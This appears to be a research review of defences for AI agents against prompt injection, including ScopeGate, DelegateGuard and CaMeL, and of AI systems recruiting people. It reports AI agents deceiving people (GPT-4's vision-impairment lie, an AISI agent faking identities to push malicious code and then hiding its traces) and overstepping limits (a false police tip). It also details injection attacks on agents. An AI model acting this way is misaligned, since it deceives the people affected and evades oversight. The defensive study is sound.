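Dantuluri and Sundi came to the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of the model. They also read the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorisation. They note that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, does somewhat better. Its access tokens expire quickly and work for only one server, but it has no way to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another.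 Everyone involved in these two audits has their own control to promote, but the frameworks' code is public, so anyone can repeat the inspection.

### A redirected payout

Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, is a short piece of conventional code between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of the following hold:

- The deployer's policy lists the tool.
- Every argument that the policy restricts has an approved value.
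- For payments and refunds, the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- If the policy requires protection against repeated requests, the surrounding software has supplied a key that identifies this one.

If any condition fails, or the check itself hits an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

His demonstration uses an agent that can change the bank account into which a shop receives its money. The deployer has approved one account, acct_MERCHANT_001. After reading something an attacker wrote, the agent asks to change the account to acct_ATTACKER_999. A fixed output stands in for the misled model so that the test gives the same result each time. With LangChain's defaults, the change goes through because the tool exists and the value has the right format. With ScopeGate, the call meets the first condition because the policy lists the tool, but it fails the second because the policy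 does not list the account, so the tool never runs. ScopeGate does not have to detect that the attacker's text is malicious, or even have access to it.

A list of approved accounts works only if it comes from outside the model. An injected instruction can change which account the agent asks for, but not a list the model cannot write to. Mellafe Zuvic applies this strictly and allows no part of the policy to come from a model's output, even if the deployer prepares the policy long before the conversation. Otherwise an attacker who can corrupt the request might also corrupt the list.

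He wrote 48 calls designed to evade the check, using tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and misspelled tool names. ScopeGate refused all 48. He then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each attempt had failed. The attacker made 29 unauthorised attempts, none of which succeeded. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate ones that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

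A comparison with an approved list will refuse an unlisted account however an attacker words the email, so these tests mainly check for programming mistakes. They caught one in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount because it used a naive comparison with the ceiling, and any such comparison with NaN is false.

Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros apply only to the attacks he wrote and the attacker's 40 rounds, and do not prove a bypass impossible. The attacks he did not test include timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy. ScopeGate also does not control what the agent tells its user. Ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often it would obstruct real business.

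An approved list suits a payout account, which rarely changes. An agent that pays suppliers is harder to restrict this way, because someone has to approve each new supplier and a fraudster can try to deceive that person instead. The ceiling applies to each call separately. The published procedure keeps no running total, so an agent could make many payments just below the ceiling to an approved account, provided each had its own key. The gap is general. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no type of mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of its authority in relation to the task.

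The location of a check also affects what it can decide. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send her salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service can use only the valid credential and the outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside email or let this message through. A check in the orchestrator can compare the message with the user's task and with a record of where the request came from. However, a sub-agent that contacts the email service directly would bypass the orchestrator's check, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in both places.

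### Narrowing authority at each handover

ScopeGate compares every call with a fixed policy and takes no account of how the agent came to have its task. In the invoice example, the user's restriction to reading disappeared when one agent passed work to another. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, address this by making the restriction part of what the first agent hands over. Each agent receives a capability, in Hardy's sense, that refers to a grant

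G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the purpose. L is the set of labels for the data it may move, O the operations it may perform, and S the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. When an agent delegates part of its task, the new grant G′ must satisfy

p′ ≤ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d

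where p′ ≤ p means that the new purpose falls within the old one. So the second agent can receive the same data, operations and destinations or fewer, but never more. A monitor outside the models checks each message, upload, memory write and delegation against the grant. It also refuses the action if anyone has revoked a grant further up the chain, which stops a worker from carrying on after the user cancels the task.

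Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator assigns the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant lets it transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains an instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting. If the worker tries this, the monitor blocks it because the address is not in S. The worker cannot get around the block by creating a helper with wider access, since the helper's destinations must be a subset of the worker's.

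Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows. One small open model requested the attacker's action in 42 of them and another in 44, and the monitor refused every request. The researchers acknowledge that any correctly implemented monitor would do this, because every attack required an action outside the grant. They learned more from running whole workflows with scripted agents under several controls.

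| Control | Attacked workflows that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels that restrict where data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations. It did better in ten further tests, in which a worker either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions, which the fixed list permitted.

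The 20% that still leaked all came from a code-review workflow, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such a leak, because it decides only by holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and the state of the chain. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that matches on all of these but contains a secret. Stopping the leak requires examining the content, but the filter that did so also blocked 80% of the legitimate tasks.

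DelegateGuard's protection also depends on the initial grant. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant as a convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, because DelegateGuard was correctly enforcing a grant that was too broad. Only the attacks that relied on revoked authority still failed. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, which also narrows authority at each handover, depends on the initial grant too. In their simulation, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions, mostly because they had defined the sub-agents' tasks so narrowly.

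Signing the messages between agents does not replace checking permission. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) replaced a reviewing agent with a routine that held the signing key and approved everything. The executing agent carried out every unsafe task when it checked only the signature, and none when it checked a separate policy, with or without the signature. The researchers ran this comparison once, on 60 tasks, and wrote both the policy and the tasks themselves. But the reasoning does not depend on the sample, because whoever holds the key can sign anything.

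They also tried to deceive a real reviewing model with a forged approval inside a document. The model approved no unsafe tasks, but it became so cautious that it rejected about half of the legitimate ones. A deployer who relies on the model's caution may therefore lose legitimate work.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

DelegateGuard assumes that a misled model may request anything, and limits which requests take effect. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to request. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content when the program calls for it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value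 came from, and can apply security policies before each tool call. This tracking is a practical technique related to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes a program for this task without seeing the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes may distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program is already complete. If the program has branches, untrusted data can still affect which one runs.

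In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when several agents cooperate. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-authored CaMeL. The team tested five models on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

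Two older models account for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested.

CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed. On AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on industrial maintenance, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This happened mainly because the privileged model commits to a program before it sees any data. If a search reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can take it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for it. The researchers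 also had to document in advance what each tool returns, since the privileged model cannot work out the format from a result. A deployer using GPT-5.5 would therefore complete fewer tasks and gain no measurable protection against these attacks, so the case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on whether it stops attacks that the benchmark does not contain.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another, even if every agent runs CaMeL correctly. In one test, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's privileged model never read the database, but its program put the summary, including the instruction, into an English message to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as the user's request and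 added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that keeps data out of the instructions. No attack in the benchmark then succeeded, and on AssetOpsBench the success rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

These tests used no security policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the agent's plan. But an attacker may not need to change the plan. If the program takes a recipient's address from a document, whoever wrote the document can supply the address. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks succeeded in one category of trials with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which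 they report avoids this trade-off. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes the same dependence on policies for attacks that falsify data. The strictest policies stopped these attacks, but complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

### Whether capabilities solve the problem

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, makes the strong claim that a capability system has "No confused deputies." It proposes that an agent should request capabilities for each task instead of keeping broad access for a whole session. An agent summarising first-quarter reports would ask for permission to read only the folder containing them, for five minutes. If a report contained an order to delete all files, the agent might try to obey, but the server would refuse because the agent had no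 capability to delete files.

The refusal does not depend on the model's judgement, so it would hold however the order was worded. But the agent chose which permissions to ask for, and it chose well because the task was simple and it had not yet read anything hostile. If it finds halfway through that it needs another folder, it will ask for access after reading the reports, when an attacker may already be influencing it.

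DelegateGuard checks a call against permissions in about 1 to 2 microseconds. Surapani and colleagues expect a check that has to reason about the scope of the task and the origin of each value to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. DelegateGuard is fast because someone has already turned the user's request into sets of labels, operations and destinations, which is the hard part for most requests.

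In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". The permission allows a flight to Tokyo on that date for up to $1,500, a limit the user never mentioned. The cheapest flight costs $847, but a check based on this permission would also allow one at $1,400, which the user didn't ask for. A lower limit might block the booking on a day when fares are high. To enforce "cheapest", the check would need a trustworthy list of fares, but the agent gets its fares from outside sources.

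A model could translate the request into permissions, but then, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the model would be writing the policy that governs it. Models also make translation mistakes that are hard to notice. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote policies in a single attempt made errors in 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid an action. A typical faulty policy compiled without errors but lacked the rule that would have forbidden the action. The figure is a baseline for comparison with a more careful method, so it does not represent the best that models can do.

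The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) limits the model's role in setting the rules. The model turns the user's request into code, and conventional software derives exact rules from that code. For clearly specified tasks, the system allowed all 100 legitimate runs and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Another 29 tasks left some value open or referred to it indirectly, so the system asked the user. Asking seems right when a request is unclear, but human approval is a weak safeguard when the person sees only the agent's account of what it is about to do.

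Even when an agent's permissions are correct, an attacker can misuse it by influencing its data, as in the small programs that Rajani and colleagues tested. In Semgrep's example, an attacker could plant false sales figures in a report, and the agent's summary would mislead the user even though the agent never exceeded its authority.

The difficulty is greatest when the user tells the agent to do what a document says. In one trial in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model never read the file, but it wrote a program that would carry out whatever tool instructions the file contained, which gave the file's author control of the tools. A policy check can limit the damage, but it cannot determine which of the file's instructions the user would have wanted. Garby, Gordon and Sands report that four independently designed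 defences leave much the same few cases unsolved, including one where a document directs a payment. CaMeL's designers treat that case as outside the problem they set out to solve.

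## People recruited by AI systems without knowing the purpose

A monitor can block an agent's tool call, but it can't control a person the agent asks for help. An agent with access to email or a job site can ask someone to make a phone call, open an account or approve a piece of software, and that person may not know who is asking or why. The best-known example is a test of GPT-4 that became public in March 2023. The researchers did more of the work in that test than short accounts of it suggest.

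### The TaskRabbit test

Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) describes how GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks him to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asks whether he is talking to a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one, and tells him it has a vision impairment. The worker then provides the answer.

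ARC Evals, the research group that ran the test and later became METR, published a fuller transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*. In the opening prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. The idea of hiring someone therefore came from the researchers. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen.

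The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and sent him the details, and he soon opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate the problem to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent him a screenshot, and he solved the CAPTCHA. The site then showed a second one, and the worker asked his question. The model came up with the lie itself. He solved the second CAPTCHA too, but it had expired by the time the model had left him a five-star review and a 10% tip. The researcher ended the test there, so the model never got into the account.

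ARC Evals says that it allowed such help at the time to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, and that under its later method it did not help agents that got stuck. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the blogger thinkingaides suspects that very few people have read the six-page transcript.

The test is reasonable evidence that a 2023 model could invent a plausible excuse when a worker questioned it, although the prompt had already given it a false name. It is poor evidence that the model could recruit people by itself, because the researchers chose the method, supplied the money, and stepped in when the model was about to try something else.

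### What the worker did not know

The TaskRabbit worker asked whether he was dealing with a machine. He did not need to ask what the job was, because the description stated that 2Captcha solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. A recruited person may be ignorant of any of these facts:

- that the requester is an AI system
- what larger plan the task serves
- that the task is harmful or unlawful

A person can know some facts about a task and not others. A courier booked by a florist's AI system may assume that a person booked him, but the mistake makes no difference because delivering flowers is harmless. A courier who carries a sealed parcel for a smuggler may know that his customer is human, but not what the parcel is for or that carrying it is a crime. Someone who sits job interviews under another person's name knows that the task is deceptive, whether a person or an AI system is paying.

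An unwitting intermediary is a person or system that carries out a step in a plan without knowing the fact that makes the step harmful. A task is usually not harmful just because an AI system requested it, so a florist's courier who doesn't know that an AI system placed the order does not qualify. The TaskRabbit worker does, because helping a program past a CAPTCHA defeats the purpose of the test, and the model's lie led the worker to believe they were helping a person with poor eyesight.

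A worker may also know all the facts and still not know that the task is unlawful. For example, he may understand that a stranger will collect a bonus for each account he registers, but not realise that this is fraud. The difference between not knowing the facts and not knowing the law matters for blame. The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency covers offences that someone commits through a person who does not know what he is doing.

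### How dividing a plan hides its purpose

GPT-4 hid its purpose from the worker by lying to him. A requester can often hide a plan without lying, by dividing it into tasks that look ordinary and describing each one truthfully.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) sketches a plan in which several workers each confirm a fact about an organisation, such as its opening hours or whether particular staff are present. Software collects the answers. Each worker knows what he was asked to find out, but only the requester knows what the answers are for. If the answers help someone plan an intrusion, the harm comes from combining them, and no worker has them all.

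Even a careful worker may be unable to work out the purpose from his own task. Let d be the task description and H the possibility that it belongs to a harmful plan. By Bayes' rule, how much the description should change his suspicions depends on the ratio

P(d | H) / P(d | not H)

If harmful and honest requesters are equally likely to post this description, the ratio is 1, and the worker's estimate that the request is harmful should stay at the general rate of harmful plans. The ratio is probably close to 1 for a request to confirm a library's opening hours. If one such request in a thousand served a harmful plan, a worker who refused them all would turn away 999 honest requesters for each harmful one, so it would be reasonable to accept.

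Dividing a plan into separate tasks hides harm only when the harm depends on how the tasks fit together. Posing as someone else in an interview is deceptive no matter how small a part of the plan it is. For such a task, the requester has to lie about what it involves or find someone who doesn't mind the deception.

None of this requires an AI system. Employers routinely divide work for legitimate reasons, and criminals have long done it too. But an AI system could reduce the effort involved and the risk that a helper objects. A human organiser has to find people, brief them and gather their results, and any helpers may learn enough to object. Software can post many small tasks, pay for them and combine the answers without involving anyone besides the people who do the tasks.

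### Job postings on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people, launched in February 2026. A requester posts a task with a price and the number of workers wanted, and the site holds the payment in escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, collected the 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February.

Requesters can use the website directly or connect software to it, with either an access key or the Model Context Protocol. The site's server gives each account an identifier that depends on how it connects, which let the researchers count postings by channel. The website accounted for 204 postings, access keys for 52, and the Model Context Protocol for 47, so about a third (99) came through the two software channels.

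A programmatic posting is not necessarily autonomous, since a person can write a script that posts tasks or approve each posting that an agent drafts. The figure may also understate automation, since software can operate an ordinary browser. Mehta and Deshkumar found several further signs of automation. One account made 20 postings under three display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Some postings gave 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, as the place to submit results. Workers could not have reached the requester there, so probably nobody read those postings before they went up. These signs are good evidence that software did the posting, but not that an AI system decided to hire anyone.

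The clearest abuse in the data came from people who used the site for fraud. The evidence that agents hired people without their users' approval is only suggestive. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently connected to a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks. Another account asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar cannot rule out that a person was behind either account. They observed no posts by agents that an attacker had hijacked through prompt injection, although an agent connected to the site could in principle be used this way.

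The site labelled the requester as "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. A worker could not tell from the label who was asking, even if no requester had lied. But RentAHuman presents itself as a place where AI agents hire people, some accounts had names like "Claude" and "OmegaAI Bot", and one posting commissioned a design for a robot's shell with the explanation "I need a body." A sensible worker would suspect that an AI system might be involved, but would often have no way to find out for a particular task.

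### What the postings asked for

The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, and sorted the relevant ones into six classes. The examples they describe suggest that a worker could see something was wrong with most of these tasks.

| Class | Postings | Median price per worker | What a worker could tell from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | The accounts are for someone else to use |
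| Standing in for another person | 4 | $60 an hour | The job is to pose as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | What to check or photograph, but often not why |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Someone is buying followers or comments |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | The job involves login codes |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Someone else's referral link is involved |

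Only the reconnaissance class depends heavily on workers not knowing the larger plan, and it also has the weakest evidence of abuse. Seven of its twelve postings came from an automated service that asked workers to phone a public library. Another was for photographs of a glacier with location data, and the coders also treated the soft drink delivery as reconnaissance. One posting, for a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, was plainly more worrying. For the rest, Mehta and Deshkumar show only that the same arrangement could be used for surveillance. Like the workers, they could read the task but had no access to the plan.

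There is also reason for some caution about the coding. Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 for their first judgement, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also report 24 disagreements, but the two figures cannot both be right. With 303 postings, that many disagreements would limit kappa to about 0.84, or to roughly 0.7 if about a sixth of the postings were security-relevant. Even 0.7 would be respectable agreement. A larger discrepancy is that the classes add up to 35, but the researchers count 51 abusive postings in their later test of screening rules and do not explain the difference.

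They write that the abuse could be bought for a median of $25 per worker, but that figure is the median for all the postings except two joke offers of around a million dollars. Most of the abusive classes were cheaper.

These postings are only offers, so they are weak evidence of what workers went on to do. Of the 37 that requesters had marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters get applicants to do the work and then close the task without paying. To test this, one of them applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. One attempt can't show how common this is, and some requesters may have closed tasks they no longer wanted.

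The demand for this kind of work is also older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts and solving CAPTCHAs. RentAHuman had a smaller share, but it stands out because software could place the orders directly, on a public website with no obvious moderation. Postings that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their requesters wanted.

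### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules to see what basic moderation might have caught. The rules check for features such as wording about creating accounts, contact outside the site, or a large number of places at a low price. Together they flagged 52 of the 303 postings (17.2%), of which the researchers had judged 51 abusive. The rule about many places at a low price flagged 35 on its own, including the one false alarm.

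The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same postings, so this result shows how well the rules fit this collection but not how well they would work on a new one. They also re-examined two borderline postings because the rules had flagged them, and decided that both were abusive after all. Mehta and Deshkumar call the rules a minimum baseline and expect a careful requester to evade them by rewording a posting.

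A more basic limit is that each rule applies to one posting at a time. This works for a task that looks suspicious by itself, but a truthful request for opening hours looks the same whatever its purpose. The marketplace can notice a pattern more easily than any worker because it can compare all the requests from one account. But it cannot see tasks that the requester posts elsewhere, or connect accounts that appear unrelated.

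Mehta and Deshkumar also want the site to label requesters accurately and show whether each posting came from the website or from software. A worker could then find out whether he is working for a machine, but he still wouldn't know the plan. They propose that software connecting agents to a marketplace should require human approval before an agent posts in a high-risk category. This applies per-call authorisation to hiring and would stop some of the tasks before they reached a worker. It would do little against a human fraudster who operates the agent, since he would approve the posting himself.

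### The software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a more serious attempt to use a person, which involved no hiring. On 28 July 2026 its staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

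The agents' task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

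That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone could propose a change, but the project's maintainers had to review and accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

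The agent also sent social engineering messages to other people, to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and tried to inject instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. In both cases, it was looking for a person or an AI system that could take a step it could not take itself.

AISI found no resulting harm, and it warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI does not yet know to what extent they believed the people were real.

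The AISI evidence is in one respect much stronger than the TaskRabbit test. ARC Evals told GPT-4 to hire someone and gave it a false name, whereas in the AISI case nobody suggested approaching a person, and the agent invented the identities itself.

### Authority, labour and identity

The maintainer was a potential confused deputy. The project had given this person, but not the agent, authority to accept code for the project's benefit. If the maintainer had approved the change, they would have used that authority for a party that was not entitled to it.

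One condition for a confused deputy, that the deputy had no way to tie the action to the right source of authority, is harder to assess. Hardy's compiler could not determine who had supplied the file name, but the maintainer could read the code, question the people behind it, and reject it. The false identities were an attempt to weaken those checks, because a reviewer may give some weight to other people's opinions of a proposal, and agreement among several apparent strangers is more convincing than one opinion. Had the deception worked, whether the maintainer met the condition would depend on how well the agent had hidden the malicious part. A maintainer who approved the code without looking at it would fit the condition less well, because they could have checked it.

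A worker who phones a library fits the term "confused deputy" much less well, because anyone may phone a library and he has no special permission for the requester to misuse. The AI system needs him for labour that takes a voice, some free time, or the ability to stand in a particular place. He may still be an unwitting intermediary if the call serves a harmful plan.

Identity is an intermediate case. Some of the RentAHuman postings asked workers to register with financial services that check identity documents. A worker who passes the check gains access that the requester might not have been able to get, and if he hands over the account, the service treats the requester's actions as his. The TaskRabbit worker's help was similar. A CAPTCHA tests whether the solver is human but not on whose behalf he solves it, much as the operating system at Tymshare checked the compiler and not the customer.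 In both cases, the worker lends the requester a status that the check relies on. That status is close to authority, although no one entrusted it to the worker for a particular purpose.

These differences affect which defence makes sense. A software project can require a second maintainer to approve sensitive changes, because it decides who has authority over them. A library cannot control who phones it, but it can decide what its staff tell callers. A service that relies on identity checks has to consider whether the person who passed the check is still the one using the account.

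### The fabricated police tip

Police officers also have authority that an AI system lacks. In July 2026, an AI system gave police false information, apparently without any plan to use the officers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes occasions when its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one group of cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should not have submitted.

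Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page had not described a suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out.

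Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. From the transcript, Anthropic concludes that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The message supports this reading because it asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, and someone who wanted the police to believe the tip would probably have filled them in. But people do send anonymous tips, and this is the developer's account of its own model.

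The police department says the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes it as the first known case in which a "rogue AI" appears to have tried to send the authorities a bogus tip, though "rogue" is too strong if Anthropic's account is right.

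An investigator who followed the tip would simply have been acting on false information. They would not have known that an AI system wrote the tip or that its content was invented, and they might have questioned an innocent person. They would not have been an unwitting intermediary in the sense used for the workers, because there was no larger plan hidden from them. They would not clearly have been a confused deputy either, because their authority exists for following up tips and no outside party was trying to use it.

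The police case therefore falls outside both terms, although the harm to the person questioned could have been the same. It also shows that an agent needs controls even when no one has made a malicious request. A check outside the model that blocked form submissions to real websites would have stopped the tip, whatever the model was doing when it wrote it.

### Whether people would refuse

One objection is that people, unlike compilers, can ask questions, notice that a request is odd, and refuse it, so an AI system that needs a person's help also needs that person's consent. AISI's incident partly supports this. The maintainer refused despite pressure, and a member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither needed a rule written in advance. The Philadelphia case does not support the objection, because officials have not explained why the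 tip went to spam, and no investigator had to judge it.

However, workers also need information to judge a task well. The TaskRabbit worker asked the right question but had no way to check the answer. A worker who confirms opening hours may have no reason to question the task, and if it is harmless in nearly every case, good judgement will lead him to accept it.

Some people will also accept tasks they have reason to distrust. On RentAHuman, a posting that asked workers to create accounts for someone else drew 87 applications, and the one about login codes drew 79. Applying takes little effort, and the applicants may have known less than the researchers assume or might have withdrawn later. But with this many applicants, it is hard to rely on workers refusing, particularly when they need the money.

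The effect of one person's refusal depends on what they were asked to provide. A project has only a few maintainers, and if one of them publicly rejects a proposal, the others will probably examine it more closely. But a requester who needs someone to make a phone call can ask another person, and the one who refused may never find out that the call took place. The objection is therefore stronger for people with scarce authority than for people whose labour is easy to replace.

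AISI is not reassured even by the maintainer's case. It writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer also had an advantage that most recruited workers lack, because the code was there to inspect. They could judge the change without first finding out who had sent it or whether the people vouching for it existed.

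## AI agents used to hide who is responsible

Someone who asks another person to commit a crime for him risks a refusal, and a helper who agrees may later tell the police who asked. Wrongdoers use go-betweens anyway because the act is then harder to trace to them. A go-between used for this purpose is called a cutout.

A cutout differs from a confused deputy mainly in the principal's position. Tymshare ran the compiler and lost its own billing records when a customer misdirected the program. A principal who uses a cutout chooses the intermediary and gets the result he wanted. The intermediary needs no special authority and may not be confused. A hired arsonist who knows what he is doing can be a cutout, and so can a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel.

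Cutouts are hard to recognise from outside because whether an agent is one depends on the principal's reasons for using it. Two companies could run the same agent with the same loose instructions, one out of carelessness and the other to have something to blame.

An AI agent can obscure who its principal is or what the principal intended. If a fraudster runs an agent from an account in a false name, his victims may find the agent but not him. A sales manager whose identity is known might tell an agent to meet the quarterly target and never ask how it does so. If the agent then sends customers false claims, the manager can say he never told it to lie.

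An owner can also claim afterwards that the agent acted without his direction, because it malfunctioned or a stranger took control of it. He may think of this only when investigators contact him, in which case he used the agent as an ordinary tool and made it a cutout only in retrospect. Some statutes now bar the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

Payment records may identify the fraudster. Establishing the manager's responsibility depends on what he asked for and what he knew about the results, and establishing the owner's depends on whether anyone can reconstruct what made the agent act.

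### Delegation and blame between people

Before AI agents existed, economists studied how delegation affects selfishness and blame. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could therefore get a selfish result without personally making the selfish choice.

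*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured who took the blame for how students in groups of four divided 20 points per group. Player A could choose a fair division of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point, which was all they had after an unfair division, to take up to seven points from the other players.

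When A delegated and B chose the unfair division, the receivers punished mainly B and almost spared A. Yet A could have guaranteed a fair division by choosing it himself, and he profited from the unfair one as much as B did. Players in A's role seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when the receivers could punish as when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish A more, and players in A's role delegated increasingly often.

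In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unfair division 40% of the time. This also shifted some blame away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) reports that blame moved even to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not to one who could only start a random selection.

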